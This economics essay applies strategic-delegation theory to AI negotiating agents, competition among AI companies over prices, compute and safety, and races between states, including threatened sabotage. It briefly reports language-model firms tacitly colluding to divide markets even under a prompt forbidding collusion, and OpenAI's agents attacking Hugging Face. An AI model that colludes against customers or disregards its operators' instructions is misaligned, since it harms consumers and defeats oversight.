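When firms compete by choosing quantities, the theory favours tough delegates, who make the rival cut back. In the best-known experiment with language models, a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, firms instead withdrew from each other's products. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the firms repeatedly chose how much to make of several products and ended up dividing the market without communicating. According to Lee, there were two firms and two products, and each firm gave up the product that the other could make more cheaply.

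The running figures show why this is attractive. Suppose there are two quantity markets, and each firm has a unit cost of 20 in one, where its rival's is 30, and the reverse in the other. If the firms compete in both markets, each earns 900 where its costs are low and 400 where they are high, a total of 1,300. If each sells only in its low-cost market, it earns 1,600, and customers pay 60 instead of 50.

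This result does not contradict the rule for choosing delegates. The firms met repeatedly, which allows tacit collusion whether actions are substitutes or complements. Also, no principal gave its agent an aggressive instruction to see whether the other agent would back off. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a prompt that prohibited collusion. According to Lee's summary, the prompt did not reduce collusion but an outside enforcement mechanism did, which fits Garra's finding that penalties worked better than warnings. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

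### Splitting a sum

Bargaining gives a clearer reason to want a tough agent. Suppose that two agents divide 100, and that each principal can set a minimum below which its agent must refuse. If the minimums leave something over, the agents split the remainder equally. An agent with a minimum of 40, facing one with no minimum, gets 40 plus half of the remaining 60, which is 70. In general, agent one receives

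50 + (its own minimum − the other's minimum)/2,

provided that the two minimums add up to no more than 100. If both are 60, no division satisfies both agents and each principal gets nothing.

Demands are strategic substitutes because a principal gains by raising its minimum only until the two minimums add up to 100. Its best minimum is therefore 100 minus the other side's, and the reaction curve slopes down. A higher minimum on the other side also hurts the principal, so both signs are negative, their product is positive, and the rule favours demanding more. A principal who can commit first and prove it can take almost everything. But if both choose at once, any pair of minimums that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium, and they may end up with no deal if each expects the other to give way.

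Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh sketch a *preference-selection game* in their 2025 survey *An Economy of AI Agents*. It has the same two stages as the game of managers' pay, but each principal chooses its agent's preferences instead of a contract. Minimum demands are a simple example of such preferences.

The example has a definite answer if the principals don't know in advance how much there will be to divide. Suppose the sum is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, as in the earlier example of a firm that borrows before it bargains. The agents learn the amount, but the principals have to set their minimums beforehand, and each expects the other's agent to see the minimum it sets. A principal's best minimum is one third of the difference between 100 and the other's minimum.

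| Minimums | Negotiations that end in a deal | Average for principal one | Average for principal two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sets one | 100% | 25 | 25 |
| Only principal one sets one, at 33.3 | 67% | 33.3 | 11.1 |
| Both set 25 | 50% | 18.75 | 18.75 |

When both principals choose their best minimum, each chooses 25 and half of all negotiations fail. Each would earn more if neither set a minimum, but a principal that drops its minimum while the other keeps 25 earns only 14. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the quantity market. Customers gained from the extra output in that market, but nobody gains from the failed deals here.

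### What happened when agents traded for people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees had agents based on its Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style, and their answers became their agent's instructions. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated on the company's messaging system without human involvement. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

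Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market with the same instructions. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference fell to about $1. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers.

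The strength of the model did affect the results. For the same item, a seller with Opus, the stronger model, got $2.68 more than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less than a buyer with Haiku, in a market where the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. People with Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else did, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

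Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions, but its evidence about instructions is weak. Opus was assigned at random, while people chose their own instructions, and Claude judged afterwards from the interviews which instructions were aggressive. The estimates are also imprecise. The published significance level implies that the effect of an aggressive buyer could be anything from paying about $3.30 less to paying about $4.40 more, a range that includes the $2.45 saving from a stronger model.

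Tough agents also had little leverage in this market. With over 500 items listed, an agent that met a stubborn seller could often go elsewhere, whereas in the example of splitting 100 each side can deal only with the other. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found, by contrast, that people's demographic characteristics and the way they prompt their agents both affect how well the agents do. If so, two principals who use the same model are not on an equal footing, because the one who writes better instructions still has an advantage.

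A much larger test supports the idea that tougher agents make fewer but better deals. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then took part in more than 100,000 negotiations. Warm agents reached agreement more often. When negotiations ended in agreement, dominant agents claimed more value and warm agents claimed less. Entrants who wrote dominant prompts may also have differed in other ways, such as skill, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dominance.

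### Choosing instructions with the rival's in view

No principal in these experiments chose instructions knowing what the rival had chosen, or knowing that the rival would see them. In the pricing studies, the researchers assigned the prompts. In Project Deal, people chose their own instructions, but in separate interviews before trading began. The results show how wording changes an agent's conduct, but they provide little evidence on whether a principal can use a visible instruction to change what a rival's agent does.

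In a direct test, each principal would choose from a few prompts whose effects on a particular model the researchers had already measured. Nobody could change a prompt afterwards. In half of the markets, each agent would see the other side's prompt before play began; in the rest, the prompts would stay secret. If visible prompts changed the other agent's prices or demands and secret ones did not, the instruction would be working as a commitment. Repeating the test with prices, quantities and minimum demands would show whether principals learn to choose soft agents for prices and tough ones for quantities and minimum demands. The researchers could also use Tran and Yu's forced price cuts to measure how steeply each agent responds, then calculate the best prompt and compare it with the one that principals chose.

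## Which regime AI companies are in

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, set prices for access to their models, buy computing capacity, race to build better models and decide how much care to take. Rivals may respond to one of these actions by matching it and to another by backing off, so the same company could need a soft head of pricing and a tough head of research.

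In the table, "modelled" means that the classification comes from a formal model, and "conjectured" means that it rests on looser reasoning or a few events. "Measured" would mean that someone had estimated how one company responds to a change that directly affects only another, but no classification in the table meets that standard yet.

| Action | Likely response of rivals | Better delegate | Status |
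|---|---|---|---|
| Price of model access | Match price cuts | Softer | Modelled; the 2026 cuts fit |
| Computing capacity for serving customers | Build less | Tougher | Modelled |
| Research by a clear leader | Ease off | Tougher | Modelled, with some laboratory support |
| Research by a clear laggard | The leader speeds up or slows down with the laggard | Softer | Modelled |
| Research among three or more equals | Ease off | Tougher | Modelled |
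| Making one's own models safer | Take more care too | Softer | Conjectured |
| Safety research that rivals can use | Do less of their own | Tougher | Conjectured |
| Slowing down | Slow down too, if the shared risk is high enough | Softer, if so | Modelled |

### Prices for model access

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text. Each company posts its prices and serves whoever comes, and customers can switch to another model. The industry therefore resembles a market where companies compete on price, in which prices are strategic complements.

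Some of the AI companies' conduct fits strategic complements. In June 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On July 30 it cut both prices by 80 per cent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf 2026). Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then withdrew a planned price rise for its Sonnet 5 model. An earlier report is stronger evidence because it concerns a motive. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI was considering drastic cuts ahead of similar cuts it expected from Anthropic.

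But the simultaneity problem arises here too, because both companies were losing customers to cheap Chinese models and so had reason to cut prices whatever the other did. On one platform, DeepSeek's share of usage rose from 1 per cent in April to 17 per cent in May. OpenAI's computing costs might serve as an instrument, since Hindustan Times reports that the company had secured computing at far lower prices than those now available. An analyst who knew how much of OpenAI's price cut came from this advantage could estimate Anthropic's response to it, but outsiders can't see the companies' costs.

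List prices are also an imperfect measure of what customers pay, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Realtid cites tests in which Luna, at its highest setting, performed about as well as DeepSeek's V4 Flash but cost nearly twice as much per task, even after the price cut.

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic respond to each other's prices, the gain from a soft head of pricing may be tiny. Many of the Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them. Competition among the firms that host such a model should keep its price near the cost of running it, so that price is unlikely to rise much when OpenAI's does. A soft head of pricing would lose sales to these rivals without leading them to raise their prices.

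### Computing capacity

Competition over capacity is closer to the quantity market. A company that has already built data centres or signed long leases can serve extra customers cheaply, so rivals that see its capacity have less reason to build their own. Building early to discourage rivals is the top-dog strategy, and data centres suit it because they are easy to see and expensive to abandon. Buying early can also raise the price of chips and electricity for later buyers.

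Companies' spending plans for 2026 nevertheless rose together, either because each builds more when the others do or because growing demand could raise all their plans at once. Suppose that the firms in the quantity market choose capacity and that firm one commits first, so it builds 40 units and firm two builds 20. If demand then grows so that the price is 120 minus total output, firm one builds 50 units and firm two builds 25. Both plans rise by a quarter, although firm one's commitment still reduces firm two's capacity from 33.3 units to 25.

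AI companies use the same chips to train new models as to serve customers, and rivals may respond differently to the two uses. Spending totals combine both uses, so a company can't infer its rivals' reaction curves from them.

### Research as a contest

A research race differs from both markets in the running examples because the companies compete for a prize. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, finds that a favourite will commit to more effort than it would choose in a simultaneous contest, and an underdog will commit to less.

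Suppose that winning is worth 100 to the leader and 50 to the laggard, perhaps because the leader has more customers for a better model. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, and it pays for its effort whether it wins or not. If the leader's effort is x₁ and the laggard's is x₂, the leader's expected payoff is

100 × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁,

and the two reaction curves are

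x₁ = √(100x₂) − x₂ and x₂ = √(50x₁) − x₁.

The two companies' best-response curves cross where the leader's effort is 22.2 and the laggard's is 11.1. Near this point, an extra unit of effort from the laggard makes the leader add about half a unit, because the race has become closer. An extra unit from the leader makes the laggard cut about a quarter of a unit, because its chances have worsened. More effort by either company hurts the other. Multiplying the sign of this harm by the sign of the rival's response gives a positive product for the leader, who should do more, and a negative one for the laggard, who should do less.

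| Who commits first | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22.2 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| Leader | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Laggard | 18.75 | 6.25 | 56.3 | 6.25 |

The leader wants a tougher delegate and the laggard a softer one. Suppose the leader appoints a head of research who values winning at 200 instead of 100. The new head puts in 32 units, the laggard cuts back to 8, and the leader's payoff rises to 48. The laggard does best with someone who values winning at 33.3 instead of 50, as in the last row of the table. Most of the benefit then goes to the leader, just as most of the benefit of a soft manager in the price market goes to the rival. The leader would even rather have the laggard commit to a modest effort than drive it out of the race.

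*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) tested this kind of contest in the laboratory. Favourites who moved first put in more effort than in the simultaneous equilibrium, and underdogs often chose their best response. Total effort used up significantly more of the prize than it would in the simultaneous equilibrium. In the example, total effort rises from 33.3 to 50 when the leader commits first.

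The advice changes when there is no clear leader. Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proves that commitment gains nothing in a large class of contests between two equal players but helps when there are more than two. If three equal companies each value winning at 100, each puts in 22.2 and expects to earn 11.1. If one commits to 37.5, the other two cut back to 18.75 each, and its payoff rises to 12.5. Dixit finds that any company will commit to extra effort if none of its rivals is an odds-on favourite. When several companies are close to the frontier, each therefore has a reason to appoint a tough head of research, and they all end up worse off when they all do so.

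*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who show that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

The contest model leaves out two important features of AI research: runners-up still sell their models, and laggards learn from the leader. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead also accelerates the field. Laggards may speed up because the leader has shown them what works, whereas in the contest model they slow down when the leader speeds up. If this learning effect is strong enough, a tough leader could end up with faster rivals.

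### When one company's caution spreads

If a disaster would hurt every AI company, each benefits when a rival takes more care. So whether a company should take more care to influence its rivals depends on whether they would respond with more care or less.

Suppose a company is worth 100 if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one, and that either of two companies' models could cause a disaster. Company two can take a precaution that reduces its own model's risk from 20 to 10 per cent. If company one's risk is 50 per cent, the precaution raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 40 to 45 per cent, which is worth 5 to company two. If company one's risk is 10 per cent, the chance rises from 72 to 81 per cent, which is worth 9. If the precaution costs 7, company two will take it only if company one is careful. Care is a strategic complement here because preventing one disaster gains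 a company little if its rival is likely to cause another.

With safety research that everyone can use, by contrast, one company does less when the other does more. Suppose that both companies need a fix for a fatal flaw, and company two could fund a project with a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The project is worth 9 to company two if company one has a 10 per cent chance of finding the fix on its own, but only 5 if company one has a 50 per cent chance. If the project costs 7, company two will fund it in the first case but not in the second.

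Customers can also give AI companies a financial reason to be careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that a company providing a model has no liability for accidents and suffers no direct damage to its reputation, so its return on safety comes through the fee it negotiates with the firms that build on the model. If those firms pay more for a safer model, a careless provider may have to match the safety of a careful competitor.

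Caution is easier for a rival to exploit when it slows a company down. In the research contest, if the leader cuts its effort from 22.2 to 15, the laggard raises its own from 11.1 to 12.4. If the laggard slows down instead, the leader slows down too. But the contest leaves out disasters, and the risk of one could give a laggard its own reason to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, include them. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The paper compares *racing*, in which both firms always go at full speed, with *pacing*, in which a leader may wait for safety and its rival to catch up, after which both firms advance at the same rate as safety.

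The result depends on the *effective hazard*, a single number that summarises how dangerous racing is:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as the rival's capability grows. In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1.

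The example sets the hazard at 0.9, where both outcomes are possible. Two equal firms that start level with safety each earn 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, measured relative to their initial rate of profit. But if a rival always races, a firm slightly ahead of it earns 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.345 by continuing to race. A cautious delegate therefore helps only if the rival will respond by being cautious too. Nobody knows the real hazard, so the model can't show which of the three cases AI companies are in.

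Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model for a fixed time before releasing it and so build a lead before rivals respond. With the same figures and a constant risk, pacing breaks down if a firm can secretly build a lead that would raise its profit by more than about 84 per cent.

Experiments have so far shown little about how real companies would behave. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a two-player game in which unsafe development earns more in every round but builds up a private risk, and the company with the most progress wins. Language models adopted more extreme policies than people did, so they are poor stand-ins for human managers in such tests.

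### A promise to pause that depends on the lead

Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, made pausing depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that have such a model, or are close to having one, can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying development until it can.

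Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. So it expects rivals to exploit caution. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The promise to match careful competitors resembles a price-matching rule, because it reduces what a rival loses by being careful. But the promise no longer applies if even one competitor with a highly capable model is careless. It is also a weak commitment. Rivals can read the policy, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead and whether the evidence is strong enough, and it can change the policy with its board's approval. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026, although the latest still lists the appendix on competitors.

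The argument that careful companies should stay in front also carries a risk, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the "Saviour's Trap". If companies invest different amounts in safety, the one that considers its own system safer has an extra reason to move first. This part of the paper's analysis is preliminary.

In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement saying that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. These statements fit the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms would pace together but not alone, but they would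 also suit companies that preferred to keep racing.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. The only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with employee-like access who check safety practices and report incidents. Limits on the pace of progress would need coordination across the industry and between governments.

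OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Later that month, six companies signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

This looks like companies taking more care because others did. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says job candidates help drive it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. His account is first-hand, but he has a stake in it and gives no figures. The companies also had a shared reason to act, since OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer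 and Anthropic had reported similar, less severe incidents.

Matching a promise to admit evaluators is also much easier than matching a slowdown. Both companies launched products on October 7, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Neither fact suggests that either company slowed down because the other had. But neither proves that a company broke its word, because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training, and most of the year that METR studied came before his essay.

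The companies have only partly kept their promises about outside evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner and that Anthropic will pay for the work. OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. In December, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz said in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they had promised, partly because they had intellectual property to protect.

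Evaluators could still make a slowdown easier to sustain by shortening the time a company can hide its progress. To do that, they would have to tell rivals how fast the company is advancing as well as whether it follows its own rules. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted much of METR's report because details of what was speeding up its research could help others go faster.

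OpenAI has suggested a way around this problem. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, in November it published figures on how its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had improved over time, and proposed using them to measure pace. If outside evaluators checked such figures, rivals could see how fast a company was moving without learning its methods.

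## Which regime states are in over AI: security and diplomacy

Governments also choose delegates, such as the minister who runs an AI programme and the envoy who negotiates over it. Each side's effort threatens the other in security but helps the other in diplomacy over a shared problem. A government may therefore need a soft delegate for security and a tough one for diplomacy, even when it faces the same rival in both.

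### An arming game with fear and greed

Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, describe two countries that each decide whether to arm without knowing what the other will do. Arming costs c. A country that arms while its rival doesn't gains μ, which stands for greed. A country caught unarmed loses d, which stands for fear. If the rival arms with probability p, arming is better than staying unarmed by

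μ − c + (d − μ) × p.

Arms are therefore strategic complements if the loss d is larger than the gain μ, and strategic substitutes if d is smaller. The table gives one country's payoffs in an example of each kind, with an arming cost of 4.

| | Complements (gain 2, loss 6): rival arms | Complements: rival doesn't | Substitutes (gain 6, loss 2): rival arms | Substitutes: rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
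| Arm | −4 | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Don't arm | −6 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The country does best to copy its rival under complements and to do the opposite under substitutes.

Countries seldom know each other's costs of arming. Suppose each country's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8 and its rival can't see it. Under complements, the quarter of countries with costs below 2 arm whatever they expect their rival to do. Countries with slightly higher costs then arm for fear of meeting one of these, which gives countries with still higher costs a reason to arm. This continues up to a cost of 4, so half of all countries arm. If costs ranged only from 0 to 5, it would continue until every country armed. Under substitutes, uncertainty restrains countries instead. Three quarters would arm against a rival certain to stay unarmed, but only half arm when the rival might arm too.

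A visible delegate changes what the rival expects. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), note that the hawkish action can be to choose a hawkish agent, as when voters pick a hardline party. Suppose a country with a cost of 4 can appoint a leader known always to arm or never to arm.

| Leader | Chance that the rival arms, complements | Country's payoff, complements | Chance that the rival arms, substitutes | Country's payoff, substitutes |
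|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the country's cost, which the rival can't see | 50% | −3 | 50% | −1 |
| Known never to arm | 25% | −1.5 | 75% | −1.5 |
| Known always to arm | 75% | −3.5 | 25% | 0.5 |

The country does best with the dove under complements and with the hawk under substitutes, as the rule for choosing delegates predicts.

Domestic politics can push a country towards the wrong leader. *The Hobbesian Trap* describes limited democracies, where a leader loses office only if the rival catches the country unarmed. If both countries are limited democracies and each leader values office at 1, a leader caught unarmed loses 7 instead of 6. When the two countries' arming decisions are strategic complements, this raises the chance that each country arms from 50 to 67 per cent.

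### Who can provoke a conflict

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* adds an extremist who knows how costly his own leader finds arming and can send a public message before the two countries decide whether to arm. Hawkish and dovish extremists both want the rival to stay unarmed.

Under complements, only a hawkish extremist has influence. His provocation makes the rival more likely to arm, which he dislikes, so he provokes only when this will frighten his own leader into arming too. With the figures above, he provokes about one time in ten, and the rival then arms 75 per cent of the time. Even when he keeps quiet, the rival arms 54 per cent of the time instead of 50, because his silence suggests that his leader may already be hawkish enough to arm without provocation. The extremist leaves both countries worse off, whatever their costs of arming.

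When arming decisions are strategic substitutes, only a pacifist has any influence. A peace rally signals that his leader will back down, which encourages the rival to arm. With the same range of costs, his country's chance of arming falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent and the rival's rises from 50 to 56 per cent, leaving his country worse off and the rival better off.

It matters a great deal whether AI is a case of strategic complements or substitutes. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjostrom (2020) find complements when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. AI would be a case of complements if a lead let one country disarm the other with little harm to itself, and of substitutes if any attempt to use such a lead would start a ruinous war. No country has yet tried to use such a lead, so the argument has to rest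 on models.

### Models of a race between states

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which teams race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. A simplified version with two teams shows the effect of a lead. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster, and each 0.1 of safety slows the team by 0.1. One team starts 0.3 ahead.

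If losing the race is as bad as a disaster, the leader can be sure of staying ahead only with a safety level of 0.3 or lower. At any higher level, the laggard could overtake it and still have some chance of a safe victory. At 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If the loser instead gets half of what the winner gets, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, because the laggard would rather lose to a fairly safe rival than win with a dangerous system. With a lead of only 0.1, these safety levels fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Risk-taking is a strategic complement here, since a leader has to take more risk when its rival is willing to.

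*Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams, more enmity between them and more information about rivals can each increase the danger. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut back on safety, so openness alone may not make a race safer.

Later models include more of the relationship between states. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe combines the dilemma of a nuclear arms race, in which states weigh power against catastrophe, with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race. A rival has reason to hurry if the first-mover advantage is large, but the risk of catastrophe is a reason to hold back. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) compare states' safety choices when they know more or less about each other's capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes their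 central question as how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets each state either pause completely or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and varies how much the winner gains over the loser. Say life without superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, is worth 100 to each state. If its rival pauses, a state should race only if winning is worth more than 118, because racing leaves it only an 85 per cent chance of surviving. If its rival races and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, pausing doesn't reduce the risk and gives up any chance of winning. A state that values winning at less than 118 will therefore make the same choice as its rival.

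In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result for two firms and suggest it may also apply to states. As in their model of pacing, one state's restraint can lead the other to hold back only if the risk is high enough. Suppose that another month of development would permanently raise a state's payoff by 2 per cent. If that month carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, the state should continue whatever its rival does. At a 3 per cent risk, it should stop if its rival does.

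If a state is slow to detect that its rival has stopped racing, both may race until disaster strikes. Fast enough detection helps, but a partial improvement can make matters worse, because each side may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also find that every equilibrium ends in disaster if each side has too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop.

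Gan adds that a follower learns from the leader. In his illustrative figures, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress this way and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The follower therefore slows down when the leader does, even if its own effort stays the same. But the leader can't rely on this for long, because the follower's own research continues.

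### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a different way to restrain a race, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, and the threat alone could stop it. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that fear of nuclear retaliation prevents a first strike. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney) explains that the sabotage could range from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

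The proposal assumes that a state will do less when its rival gets tougher. Suppose a state would gain 50 from completing a project and lose 30 if the project were sabotaged. It should go ahead only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is below 62.5 per cent. A rival that visibly prepares for sabotage can raise the state's estimate above that level, in which case the rival should appoint a tough delegate whose threat is believable.

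A threatened state might instead move its project underground, speed it up or prepare to strike first. The online critique *superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom* objects that a regime of espionage, blackmail, cyberattacks and physical attacks sounds like a hot war. It also questions why *Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a moratorium as "aspirational, but not a viable plan". If threats provoke counter-threats, a state gains by choosing a softer delegate.

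Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so the useful task is to make the threats safer. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* lists ways to do this, including clear rules for escalation, transparency about AI infrastructure and building data centres away from cities.

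This reply explains why a state would want to interfere better than it explains how the target would respond. Transparency, in particular, could either calm or provoke a rival. *The Hobbesian Trap* models arms inspections when a major power is either fearful, and attacks a smaller country that is probably armed, or greedy, and attacks one that is probably unarmed. Suppose the fearful type attacks if the chance that the country is armed is at least 60 per cent, and the greedy type attacks if it is below 30 per cent. A country that stays ambiguous, so that the major power puts the chance at 40 per cent, is safe from both types. If inspectors reveal whether the country is armed, the fearful type will attack if it is, and the greedy type will attack if it is not.

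Openness about data centres should therefore help a state that can show it is far from superintelligence and whose rivals act mainly out of fear, but it could hurt a weak state whose rivals would exploit its weakness. The dispute over MAIM is largely about the slope of a reaction curve, meaning whether a tougher stance by one state makes its rivals tougher or softer, and nobody has measured that slope.

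### Why a shared good favours a reluctant delegate

Some AI diplomacy is about producing something that benefits both sides, such as better safety tests. Let G be the two sides' total effort. Each side gets a benefit of 90G − G²/2, and its own effort x costs it x²/2. Side one's reaction curve is therefore

x₁ = 45 − x₂/2.

Efforts are strategic substitutes, as they were for the two farmers who shared a ditch. Without commitments, each side gives 30 and gets 3,150.

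If side one commits to giving only 18, side two raises its contribution to 36. Side one then gets 3,240 and side two gets 2,754. Side one can make this commitment by appointing a delegate who values the shared good half as much as side one does. If both sides appoint their best delegates, each delegate values the good about 62 per cent as much as the side that appointed them. The result is another prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gives 24.9 and gets 2,931.

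| | Effort of side one | Effort of side two | Payoff of side one | Payoff of side two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side commits | 30 | 30 | 3,150 | 3,150 |
| Side one commits to 18 | 18 | 36 | 3,240 | 2,754 |
| Both appoint reluctant delegates | 24.9 | 24.9 | 2,931 | 2,931 |
| Side two matches side one | 36 | 36 | 3,240 | 3,240 |
| Side two promises to match but cheats | 36 | 27 | 3,038 | 3,321 |

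A country can also benefit from sending a reluctant delegate when delegates negotiate a joint agreement instead of acting separately. Suppose that a project costs 60 and is worth 50 to each of two countries, and that negotiators split the gain equally. Each country pays 30 and gains 20. If country one sends a negotiator who is known to value the project at only 30, the apparent joint gain falls from 40 to 20. Country one then pays 20 and country two pays 40, so country one actually gains 30 and country two gains 10. If both countries send such negotiators, each pays 30 again. If either of these negotiators valued the project at any less than 30, it would fail, even though it costs 60 and is worth 100 to the two countries together.

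Segendorff's *Delegation and Threat in Bargaining* (1998) studies how two nations choose delegates to bargain over a public good. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005) study the same kind of choice in elections in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*. They find that voters have a reason to elect politicians who care less about the environment than the voters themselves do, and that in the extreme case the resulting treaty achieves nothing.

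*Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad 2010) shows that the advice to send a reluctant delegate can change when a majority can decide. A reluctant delegate gets better terms if the others need his consent, but they may leave him out if they don't. A keen delegate is more likely to be part of the winning majority. A treaty between the United States and China needs both countries' consent, so the case for reluctance applies to it. It is a separate question whether to send a hawkish envoy into a crisis, where the two sides are bargaining over a concession and not a shared good.

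### Matching pledges and verification

A matching pledge can turn strategic substitutes into strategic complements. Suppose side two promises to give exactly as much as side one does. Its reaction curve then slopes up, with a slope of one. Side one gives 36, because each unit of its effort brings another from side two, and each side gets 3,240. That is the most each could get if they agreed on equal efforts.

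Side one no longer gains from a reluctant delegate. A delegate who values the shared good half as much as side one does would give 30, side two would match it, and side one would get 3,150 instead of 3,240.

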